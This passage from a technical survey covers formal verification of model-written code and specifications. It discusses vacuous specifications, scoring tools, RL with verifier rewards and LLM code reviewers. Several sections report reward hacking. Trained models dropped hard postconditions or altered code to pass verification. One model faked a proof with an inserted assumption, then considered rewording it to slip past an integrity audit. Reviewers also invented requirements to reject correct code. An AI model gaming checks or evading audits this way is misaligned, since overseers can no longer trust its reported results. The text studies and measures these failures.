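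The study also shows why a high verification rate can be misleading. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond shape after `n` steps, where the shape starts as a single cell and grows by a ring of cells at each step. The correct program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 saw both the problem text and the code, it followed the text and defined the count step by step, and Frama-C couldn't prove that this definition matches the formula. When it saw only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition. The proof succeeded at once, but it would have succeeded just as easily if the code and the copied postcondition had shared a wrong formula. Overall, GPT-5.5's specifications verified 36.6% of the correct programs when it saw only the code and 25.2% when it also saw the problem.

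Feedback from the verifier helped only somewhat. The models first worked out the conditions from the problem text, then revised their specifications over up to three rounds. Averaged over the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, the revision rounds slightly lowered that share, from 28.4% to 27.8%. When the code is wrong, the proof should fail, so a model that keeps revising until the proof succeeds will gradually change its specification to match the bug.

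### What a finite set of tests leaves unproved

Let $T$ be the set of input-output pairs in the tests. A postcondition that passes agrees with the user's intent on those pairs:

$$\forall (x,y) \in T:\ (x,y) \in R_S \iff (x,y) \in R_I.$$

Faithfulness requires agreement on all pairs, of which there are usually infinitely many. Proving that a program meets the specification doesn't establish agreement outside $T$. If the specification is wrong on an input that no test covers, the verified program can be wrong there too.

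How much this matters depends on which errors the tests provoke. Both hacks that Agarwal and colleagues show for the pairing problem contain the pair (3, 6). If no competitor's program had paired two numbers with an odd common factor, the specification that ruled out only pairs of even numbers might well have passed.

More tests of the same kind might not help. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been with fewer tests and found that they hardly change beyond 25 to 50 tests per group. They conclude that their tests catch most of the errors that tests from these sources can expose. The calculation doesn't account for errors that neither the official tests nor the hacks expose.

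It is reasonable to trust a short specification somewhat beyond its tests, because a two-line postcondition has little room for exceptions at particular inputs, and an error in it will usually affect many inputs. This is less true of specifications like Gemini's count of points in circles, which are effectively programs.

Contest problems also make specifications unusually easy to test. The problem statements give the rules carefully, and Codeforces supplies official tests, a checker for outputs and many competitors looking for weak spots. Someone who asks for a function to remove duplicates has none of these. If the model that writes the specification also writes the tests, both may contain the same misreading, and the specification will then pass every test.

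## When verified code has an empty or weak specification (Spec-Harness)

A specification can fail the user by leaving out most of the required behaviour, even if everything it does state matches the request. In the extreme case, the postcondition is `true`, which every program satisfies, so a verifier accepts the code. Researchers call such a specification *vacuous*.

The model-written specification for the case-swapping method, mentioned earlier, is a less extreme example (slightly rearranged here):

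```java
//@ requires 'A' <= c && c <= 'z';
//@ ensures ('a' <= c && c <= 'z') ==> ('A' <= \result && \result <= 'Z');
public char changeCase(char c)
```

OpenJML accepts the specification, although its precondition excludes valid inputs such as `+` and its postcondition allows `Q` as the result for `a`. The specification needs a looser precondition and a tighter postcondition. Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness to show which repairs a specification needs.

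### Why a single mutation score is a poor guide

A common way to measure a specification's strength is to make mutants of the code and count how many fail verification. FormalBench, a benchmark of Java methods, reports the share that fail as a single score. For `changeCase`, with 33 mutants, the specification above scores 0.36, an empty one scores 0.09, and one with an exact postcondition for every branch scores 0.94.

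The score ranks the three correctly but gives little help to a model trying to repair a specification. Removing the faulty precondition fixes one of the two errors but raises the score only to 0.39. Even that rise is accidental, because the extra mutant fails only when OpenJML can't prove a range check in the mutated code. The highest possible score is 0.94, since two of the mutants behave exactly like the original, but a model can't tell when it has reached that maximum. If a revision makes the postcondition wrong, the original code stops verifying and the score is undefined.

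### Four scores, each decided by proof

Like Lahiri's Dafny tool, Spec-Harness tests the specification on concrete inputs and outputs, but it scores the precondition as well as the postcondition. Suppose `changeCase` has three tests, each with two wrong outputs: `a` → `A` (wrong: `B` and `a`), `Z` → `z` (wrong: `y` and `Z`) and `+` → `+` (wrong: `*` and `,`).

| Score | What it measures | A low value suggests | `changeCase` |
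|---|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | Correct outputs accepted | Postcondition too strict | 3 of 3 |
| PostComp | Wrong outputs rejected | Postcondition too weak | 1 of 6 |
| PreCorr | Valid inputs admitted | Precondition too strict | 2 of 3 |
| PreComp | Invalid inputs excluded | Precondition too weak | Undefined |

The specification rejects only one wrong output, `a` for the input `a`, because that output isn't a capital. The method doesn't fail on any character, so there are no invalid inputs to exclude and PreComp is undefined.

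These scores show that both the precondition and the postcondition need repair. Removing the precondition raises PreCorr to 3 of 3 but leaves PostComp at 1 of 6. Writing the exact postcondition then raises PostComp to 6 of 6.

To decide each check, Spec-Harness replaces the method body with a stub that fixes the input $i$ and the output $o$. It never runs the method during scoring. With $P$ for the precondition and $Q$ for the postcondition, OpenJML tries to prove two statements in parallel:

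$$P(i) \Rightarrow Q(i,o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(i) \land \neg Q(i,o).$$

A proof of the left-hand statement means the specification accepts the pair, and a proof of the right-hand one means it rejects the pair. If OpenJML proves neither within 300 seconds, Spec-Harness leaves the check out of the score.

The right-hand statement also shows why an overly strict precondition lowers PostComp. The specification can't reject `*` as the output for `+`, because its precondition excludes `+`. A model therefore can't make a weak postcondition score well on PostComp by excluding the difficult inputs.

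Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference implementation. It therefore measures how well a specification describes the code, so a specification that precisely described a bug in the code would get a perfect score. Testing a specification against the user's intent would require outputs from the user or another trusted source.

Misu and colleagues asked two doctoral students to rate 100 verified specifications, to compare the scores with human judgement. Treating a specification as adequate when PostCorr and PostComp were both at least 0.75 matched the students' overall verdict in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs, which the two postcondition scores don't fully capture. On the 55 specifications for which FormalBench's mutation score was defined, it correlated better with the students' completeness ratings than PostComp did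 (0.72 against 0.45), so it may be the better choice for ranking specifications. But only 27% of the mutants it counted as caught had violated the postcondition. The rest had timed out or failed for some other reason, which doesn't help in fixing a clause.

### What 14,936 verified specifications contained

Misu and colleagues collected specifications for 782 Java methods from two older tools and from three prompting systems, each run with six language models. OpenJML accepted 14,936 of them.

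Of the accepted specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, and in 1,888 of those cases the model had returned the method with no specification at all. In 840 cases (5.6%), the model had changed the code, usually in the body of the method, so OpenJML had verified a different program. The two groups overlap and together make up 25.7% of the total.

Spec-Harness gives all of these a score of 0. Of all the verified specifications, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, 40.1% rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones, and 35.6% did both.

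In extreme cases, a high pass rate can mean very little. With AutoSpec's simplest prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B produced outputs that passed verification for 38.5% of the FormalBench methods, but all 255 of those outputs were the original method without any annotation.

Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model, had the highest pass rates, 94.2% on one benchmark and 66.9% on the other. It starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions hold and so never refutes them, which means Houdini keeps even those that contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. Its specifications were adequate for only 2% of the tasks on one benchmark and 0% on the other.

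The 35.6% figure probably understates what current models can do, because all of the six language models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 were old by the time of the study. The experiment with coding agents is more up to date.

### Giving the scores to coding agents

Misu and colleagues gave three agents the same tasks with and without Spec-Harness. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Codex and VeriAct, an agent the researchers built, ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had ten tool calls per task and could always run the verifier. The final scores came from tests the agents never saw. In the table, a specification is adequate if it verifies and both its postcondition scores are at least 0.75.

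| Agent | Benchmark (120 tasks each) | Adequate, without → with scores | Verified, without → with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| Codex | FormalBench sample | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench sample | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| VeriAct | SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| VeriAct | FormalBench sample | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

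The share of adequate specifications rose in every row, but the rise was statistically significant only for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. Without the scores, even agents with a recent model wrote adequate specifications for only about a quarter of the FormalBench tasks, though their pass rates were around 70% to 90%.

When the agents received the scores as feedback, their pass rates mostly fell. Judged by verification alone, the feedback made them worse. Part of the fall is a real loss, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove and a specification without a proof guarantees nothing. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that reached the target scores but didn't verify. With more than ten tool calls, it might have verified some of these.

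Feedback from the verifier alone had helped much less. When the researchers used it to optimise prompts automatically, the weakest prompt improved, but no optimised prompt led to more verified tasks than the best one written by hand.

### Comparing whole specifications by proof (VerusEval)

Spec-Harness used five input-output pairs per task. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, compared specifications on all inputs at once by proving logical relations between a generated specification $(P, Q)$ and a reference specification $(P_0, Q_0)$. Verus tries to prove four implications:

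| Implication | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|
| $P_0 \Rightarrow P$ | The generated precondition is not too strict |
| $Q \Rightarrow Q_0$ | The generated postcondition is not too weak |
| $P \Rightarrow P_0$ | The generated precondition is not too weak |
| $Q_0 \Rightarrow Q$ | The generated postcondition is not too strict |

All of these results depend on the reference specification. One task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition $Q$ requires the result to have the minimum length but does not require it to come from the collection. For the collection `{[1,2], [3]}`, $Q$ accepts `[9]`, so $Q \Rightarrow Q_0$ is false, where $Q_0$ is the reference postcondition.

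Wang and colleagues ran four systems with five models on 762 Rust tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that they could evaluate. Only 42.3% of these also passed the comparison with the reference, a set of test cases, and a test for preconditions that are always false or postconditions that are always true. A higher acceptance rate didn't reliably mean better specifications. In one system, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for specifications from DeepSeek-Reasoner than for those from Llama 4 Maverick, but there was no clear difference in how many matched the reference.

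The 42.3% figure makes the specifications look worse than they are. A failed implication means only that Verus didn't find a proof, and there was no other evidence against 55% of the flagged specifications. Many of the differences were also harmless. For 69% of the accepted specifications, Verus proved the first two implications, which stop wrong programs from passing. Some of these specifications were stricter than the reference.

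The comparison also gives an idea of what tests miss. The test cases flagged 23.6% of the accepted specifications. Of those that passed every case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to their references. Wang and colleagues also measured the tests directly by making 943 small changes to specifications that matched their references. The tests caught 391 of the 394 preconditions made too strict and 334 of the 415 postconditions made too weak. They caught none of the 72 strengthened postconditions, because the reference program still satisfied them.

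The tests missed some changes because their invalid inputs violated more than one condition. In one task, the precondition required both `N > 0` and an array of length `N`. Deleting `N > 0` went undetected because every invalid input also had an array of the wrong length, so the remaining condition still rejected it. A better test set would include an input that violates only the deleted condition.

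Reviewers also found probable defects in 36 of 61 references that Wang and colleagues had picked out as suspicious. The reference for finding the minimum of an array didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven generated specifications, from five models, did require this, and the comparison had flagged all of them. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved ten of the eleven equivalent to it. The 36 defects are weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers had chosen references that looked wrong, but all 762 references had passed the verifier.

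### Training on the verdict alone

A weak specification does more damage when a model learns from the verifier. Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each attempt and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A verifier seems an ideal source of these rewards because it runs automatically and, if it works as designed, never accepts a false proof.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing Dafny code. When the reward depended only on whether the output compiled and verified, the pass rate rose, but the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference kept falling. The model had learned to leave out clauses that Dafny couldn't prove and write trivial ones instead. This is unsurprising, because deleting a postcondition is much less likely to break a proof than adding one.

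Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications that Dafny could prove to be at least as strong as the reference. It required

$$P_0 \Rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_0 \Rightarrow (Q \Rightarrow Q_0),$$

which are essentially VerusEval's first two implications, with the postconditions compared only on inputs that the reference permits. The decline stopped, at the cost of a slightly lower pass rate.

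This remedy needs a reference specification for every training example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, and Dafny checked only that they agreed with the code, so some were probably weak too. A model can earn the reward by matching a weak reference, although the reward doesn't penalize a stronger specification. On 300 harder programs that chained several functions, the 14-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded the reference 7.7% of the time, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

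### A reward with an audit above the verifier

Another option is to fix the specification in advance so that the model can't choose it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model a specification and asked it to write the code and the proof annotations, such as loop invariants. The model could run the verifier, read its error messages and revise for up to 20 turns.

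A reward for success alone teaches nothing on tasks where every attempt fails. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for each proof obligation that the verifier could prove. They sorted the obligations into categories, such as postconditions and safety checks, and calculated

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c},$$

where $r_c$ is the share of obligations in category $c$ that the attempt satisfies and $w_c$ is the weight of the category. When the model writes the code, postconditions have weight 1, safety checks 0.5 and loop invariants 0.25. The number of obligations in each category is fixed before the model starts. Otherwise it could raise its share by adding easy obligations, such as a loop invariant that is just `true`.

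The score of a submission is then

$$s = \Omega - 1\,[\text{specification altered}] - 3\,[\text{obligation assumed}] + 2\,[\text{verified honestly}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An integrity audit decides the conditions about cheating. It extracts the specification from the submission and compares it clause by clause with the original, ignoring changes of layout and order. It also searches for commands that tell the verifier to accept a statement without proof.

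For a task with four postconditions and two safety checks, an attempt that fails one postcondition and passes everything else has $\Omega = (1 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1)/1.5 \approx 0.83$.

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves everything | 3 |
| Leaves one postcondition unproved | 0.83 |
| Deletes that postcondition, and the rest verifies | At most 0 |
| Never submits anything | −1.5 |
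| Assumes the postcondition instead of proving it | At most −2 |

The audit's result has to take priority over the verifier's. If the audit only withheld the bonus of 2, the model in this example could score up to 1 by deleting the difficult postcondition, more than the 0.83 for an honest attempt, so training would favour deletion.

In one recorded episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model worked this out and inserted an assumption to fill the gap in the proof, and the verifier reported every obligation as proved. The audit penalised the submission. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

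On DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people, training raised the share of verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5% for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Training with a reward for success alone, and everything else the same, reached 71.0%, so most of the improvement came from partial credit. Training the model to imitate reference solutions lowered the share to 53.2%. The 93.5% includes help from a second model that Ma and colleagues had trained to repair proofs, without which the result was 88.7%. They also chose the best version of the model by its score on the same 124 test programs, which makes the result somewhat higher than it would be on new ones. But the model also improved on benchmarks not used in training, including one in Rust, where its success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

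Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, the rate fell almost to zero. This suggests that the model stopped cheating, although the audit detects only some kinds of cheating. It compares specifications thoroughly, but it searches for unproved assumptions using a list of forbidden commands for each language, so a command missing from the list would not be penalised.

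### What an honest proof leaves open

The audit compares the submitted specification with the one the model received, but it compares neither with the user's request. It therefore tests whether the model cheated on the proof, not whether the code does what the user meant. If the specification is wrong, code that satisfies it still earns the highest reward. In the earlier ladder example, the postcondition required only that the number of new rungs not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 would score 3. The model also had no action for reporting a faulty specification, even in the episode where it had recognised one.

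Ma and colleagues had some independent evidence from real GitHub issues, where the model had to submit both a patch to the project and a verified Python program that captured the required behaviour. At the last evaluation, 87.2% of the programs verified with their specifications intact, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests. The proof covers only the separate program, so the patch could still be wrong. Both rates rose during training, from 76.1% and 59.6% respectively, so learning to prove the behaviour may have helped with the patches too.

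Faulty specifications are common enough to matter in benchmarks. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and tests whether models can write code that provably meets them. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The researchers blocked the obvious forms of cheating, including unproved assumptions and changes to the specification. They inspected five random successes for each language and source, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language or format.

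The small sample suggests that about a quarter of the successes solved a different task from the intended one, even though a language model had already checked the translations against their sources for this kind of error. When a Dafny specification was weak enough for a trivial program to satisfy, the generating models wrote one. This wasn't cheating, and Bursuc and colleagues consider it a correct response to the task as given.

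The researchers also added the original description in ordinary language to one group of tasks. Success rates did not improve significantly and were slightly lower on average. The descriptions might have helped models write programs closer to what people wanted, but the measure couldn't have detected this, because a program that met a requirement missing from the specification would have scored no higher than one that returned the trivial answer.

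## Asking a language model whether code meets its requirements

In the simplest form of critique, a model reads the request and the code and judges whether they match. It can reject correct code (a *false rejection*) or accept faulty code (a *missed fault*). How often it makes each error depends heavily on how the question is asked.

### Four prompt forms

Researchers mostly use these forms:

1. A bare verdict. The model answers yes or no to "Does the code meet the requirement?"
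2. A verdict with an explanation.
3. A verdict with an explanation and, if the answer is no, a corrected program.
4. A rubric written first. The model lists what the code must do, checks each item, and only then gives a verdict.

In the experiments that made these forms well known, the second and third put the verdict before the explanation, and that order matters.

### The experiments by Jin and Chen

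In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) asked models to judge solutions to over 700 Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. All the solutions shown to the models were correct, so every rejection was an error. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the solutions when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when also asked to explain it, and 11.0% when asked for both an explanation and a fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from 78.0% to 67.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 59.1% to 53.0%.

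*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) added a faulty version of each task, which made it possible to measure missed faults. It extends the first paper without citing it, using the same benchmarks and the same first three prompt forms, with a newer Claude and two small open models. Because of this overlap, the two papers are not independent evidence about correct code. Even so, with the bare verdict on HumanEval, GPT-4o falsely rejected 47.6% of solutions in the first paper and 26.2% in the second, so the exact rates deserve little trust.

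The table gives the second paper's percentages for the bare verdict, then with an explanation, then with an explanation and a fix.

| Model | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: faulty code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 → 59 → 73 | 2 → 0 → 0 | 36 → 74 → 88 | 4 → 0 → near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 → 34 → 36 | 2 → 1 → 1 | 59 → 56 → 62 | 7 → 7 → 5 |
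| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 → 23 → 34 | 9 → 7 → 5 | 35 → 35 → 40 | 10 → 11 → 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 87 → 84 | 17 → 7 → 6 | 75 → 92 → 88 | 4 → 0 → 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 → 31 → 49 | 7 → 15 → 5 | 61 → 48 → 74 | 5 → 7 → 4 |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. Asking for both an explanation and a fix made every model reject more correct code than asking only for a verdict, on all three benchmarks. On QuixBugs, false rejections ranged from 25% to 53% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and from 33% to 78% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Missed faults were also more common on QuixBugs, reaching 40% for Mistral.

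The stricter prompts usually caught a few more faults, but they also rejected many more correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o's missed faults fell from 19 to almost none, while its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o misjudged 44% of these programs, whereas a reviewer that rejected everything would misjudge half.

### Why explaining led to more rejections

This result is surprising because models usually answer better when they reason step by step. Jin and Chen call the pattern *overcorrection*. A model that has to justify its verdict and repair the code tends to assume that something needs repair. In the second paper, they sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. The model invented a requirement in another 14.1%, claimed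 a mistake in handling a boundary case in 13.2%, and misread the request in 11.7%. Complaints about style were rare.

These categories describe what the models wrote after deciding, which may not reflect why they decided. The longest prompt asks for yes or no first, and then for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no. A model that follows it gives its verdict before any visible reasoning, and the requests for an explanation and a fix both assume the code is faulty.

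Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested the effect of order. The benchmark has 114 pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs written in the language Verilog, with simulations to confirm which is which. Mahmud varied the prompt for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B, and their average accuracy was as follows:

| | Short reason | Step-by-step reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
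| Reason first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped only when it came before the verdict. Mahmud found 15 responses in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In one, the task called for an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. Gemma 4 gave the verdict "correct", then wrote that the code was buggy because it computed XOR, the opposite. When the models gave their reasoning first, they judged all 15 cases correctly.

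When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, its false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its missed faults rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

The order of the answer and explanation explains why Jin and Chen's models gained nothing from their explanations. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o rejected twice as many correct HumanEval programs when it had to explain its answer, whether it judged the program correct or incorrect. Overcorrection may explain that increase, at least for GPT-4o.

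### When the reviewer may have a point

The second paper includes a model's explanation for rejecting a faulty program that counts the digits of a number. The program's loop removes one digit at a time and should stop at 0, but is written to stop at 12. The model correctly rejected the program, but gave the cause as missing logic instead of a wrong value. It also stated that the loop stops too early on all three test inputs. The loop does stop too early on 12345, which becomes 12 after three passes, but it would run forever on 11223305 and 4123459, which never become 12.

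The corrected program shows how a false rejection can arise. If the input is 0, the loop never runs and the program returns 0, although 0 has one digit. None of the three tests uses 0, so the program counts as correct. A reviewer looking for something to fix could easily find this case and reject the program, and the benchmark would record the rejection as an error. Jin and Chen would probably classify the rejection as overthinking an edge case, but some users would want the answer 1.

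Some false rejections are disagreements about what the request means. In Mahmud's experiment, there was only one design that all 12 models failed on, and its specification didn't match the reference solution. Such cases can't explain most of GPT-4o's rejections, which rose sharply while the programs stayed the same.

### Safeguards

In their first paper, Jin and Chen proposed two prompts that don't ask for a fix. One is a simple rubric that has the model list what the code must do and then check each item. In the other, the model describes what the request requires, separately describes what the code does, and compares the two descriptions. On HumanEval, the share of correct code that GPT-4o accepted rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the rubric and to 85.4% with the comparison. On MBPP, the rubric lowered that share from 63.7% to 48.3%.

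Both prompts put the analysis before the verdict, which fits Mahmud's result. But Jin and Chen tested them only on correct code, where a reviewer that accepted everything would score 100%, so some of the gain may come from the prompts making the model more likely to accept any code, correct or not.

The second paper proposes a filter that uses the model's fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs the original and the fixed program on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o.

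| Original | Fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Ask the model again, up to twice |

Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Missed faults rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

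These figures overstate the filter's usefulness, because it uses the benchmark's own tests. Anyone who has reliable tests can run them without asking a model for a verdict. In ordinary use, only the model-written tests would be available. The filter would keep the rejection of the digit counter if GPT-4o happened to write a test with input 0 and expected output 1. It would then rely on GPT-4o's reading of the request, which may differ from the user's.

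Jin and Chen also suggest making the reviewer cite the requirement that the code violates and give an input that makes it fail. They didn't test this, but it would give the user something to check. Structured certificates develop this idea further.

### What critique can do without a formal language

A critique can cover requirements that nobody has formalised. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this on small scientific computations, each with a program, a log, a results file and a report. In 25 of them, Dong put the same wrong number in the log, the results file and the report. Automatic checks that compared these files found nothing because the files agreed. A model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 objections rested on wrong calculations. Rerunning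 the programs would also have exposed most of the errors.

Models can also read a whole project. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a repository and write a rubric for a GitHub issue. Its items covered matters such as whether a patch changes more than it needs to or weakens existing tests, which would be awkward to express in logic. Each item $i$ has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. A second model sets $s_i$ to 1 if the patch satisfies the item and 0 otherwise, and the patch's score is

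$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The researchers used the scores to choose among 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. With patches from Qwen3-Coder, choosing at random resolved 39.6% of the issues, using tests written by an agent resolved 49.0%, using a model to judge patches without a rubric resolved 50.2%, and using the rubric resolved 54.2%. A perfect choice would have resolved 65.6%.

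The rubrics were sometimes too strict. When patches passed the official tests but scored low on the rubrics, GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric items they failed as useful, such as those that identified a missed edge case, and 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful.

The best reviewers now reject correct code much less often than GPT-4o did. In Mahmud's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of correct designs and missed 3.5% of faults, even when it gave its verdict first. But GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of correct designs. All the designs were short, with at most 134 lines.

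### Faults that survive testing

Most of Jin and Chen's faulty programs were mutants, whose artificial faults are easier to catch than real ones. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Faults in code that has already passed its tests are much harder to find.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a web framework. The models could read the repository and run their own tests. Every patch had passed the benchmark's usual tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model at any setting accepted fewer. The models rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, probably in part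 because the researchers had instructed them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

The 45% may overstate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

Dong found a similar pattern with short Python functions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading by a GPT-5.6 model caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. In a smaller experiment, adding one sentence that told the model to look for what the visible tests didn't cover increased its catch from 10 of the 56 faulty programs to 25.

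Models from three families all failed to flag the same 57 of Dong's 110 faulty functions. Two models that later rated these 57 cases agreed that in 44 of them, the description didn't specify the behavior the hidden test required. A better reviewer might point out the ambiguity, but would need the user to resolve it.

A model can read a whole repository and still miss the faults that people care about. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched repositories for bugs and found at most 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed. A panel of model judges considered most of the reported bugs real, but these bugs tended to be local faults such as wrong comparisons. The maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in public interfaces.

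### Trained critics

Developers can also train a model specifically to review code. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. They trained OpenAI's later reviewer to read the whole repository and run code. In their tests, GPT-5 caught more of the serious faults and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the change.

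Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some detection to reduce false alarms. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is right, they want comments with a high value of

$$p \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm takes up another 20 minutes. A comment is worth making only if the probability $p$ that it is correct is above 37.5%.

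In use at OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, though a change doesn't prove that the code was faulty. The reviewer and the code generator use the same underlying model, so the reviewer may miss the generator's mistakes. The same risk was present when GPT-5.3-Codex missed 26% of its own faulty specifications. At equal effort, the reviewer found a larger share of known faults in code written by people than in code written by the model.

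Critics can also guide an agent while it works. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small models trained on critiques from Claude Opus 4.6 gave coding agents advice every five or ten steps. The advice raised six agents' issue-resolution rates by 5.6% to 16.0%.

Training can also correct excessive leniency. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) asked an open model, Qwen3-30B, to judge 43,445 records of coding agents at work. Before training, it recognised only 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts. After training, it recognised 64% of them, and overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Accepting every attempt would have scored 66%, so the trained model's advantage over that baseline is modest. The training rewarded agreement with the projects' tests, so it did not reward rejecting a patch that passed them but didn't do what the user wanted.

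## Checking the steps of a model's argument about code

A model's verdict on code is easier to trust if a person or program can check the argument behind it. Consider a loop in C that searches a string for a character, beginning at position `start`:

```c
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
```

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked Google's Gemini models whether reading `str[i]` is safe in C code that tests `str[i]` before it tests `i < len`. In several runs the answer was yes, on the grounds that `i < len` keeps `i` inside the string. But C evaluates the two conditions from left to right, so with a string of length 3 and a `start` of 10, the program reads position 10 before it compares 10 with 3. The wrong answer came from one false step, which a checker that examined the steps could have found.

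### Turning claims into Datalog facts

Sistla and colleagues let an agent read the code and explain its answer in ordinary language. Another model call translates the explanation into Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and rules for deriving further facts. A Datalog engine then tests whether the answer follows. For the argument to be correct, two implications must hold:

$$\text{semantics of the code} \Rightarrow \text{the agent's claims}$$

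$$\text{the agent's claims} \Rightarrow \text{the property in question}$$

The claims have to be true of the code, and the property has to follow from the claims. Sistla and colleagues check only that the property follows, and leave checking whether the claims are true to future work.

Their small example shows how much this leaves open. The program below must pass only zeros to the function `output`, and the agent has to say whether it does.

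| Line | Code | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int a = 0;` | `defZero("a", 1)` |
| 2 | `int d = 2;` | `defNonZero("d", 2)` |
| 3 | `output(d);` | `outputFn("d", 3)` |
| 4 | `int c = a;` | `copy("c", "a", 4)` |
| 5 | `output(c);` | `outputFn("c", 5)` |

Two rules state that a copy of a zero variable is zero and a copy of a nonzero variable is nonzero. The rest of the check amounts to this rule:

```
isUnsafe() :- outputFn(x, l), defNonZero(x, k), k < l.
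```

The program counts as unsafe if `output` receives a variable that an earlier line set to something other than zero. The engine derives that `c` is zero because line 4 copies `a`, so line 5 is fine. But `d` became nonzero on line 2 and goes to `output` on line 3, so the engine correctly concludes that the program is unsafe.

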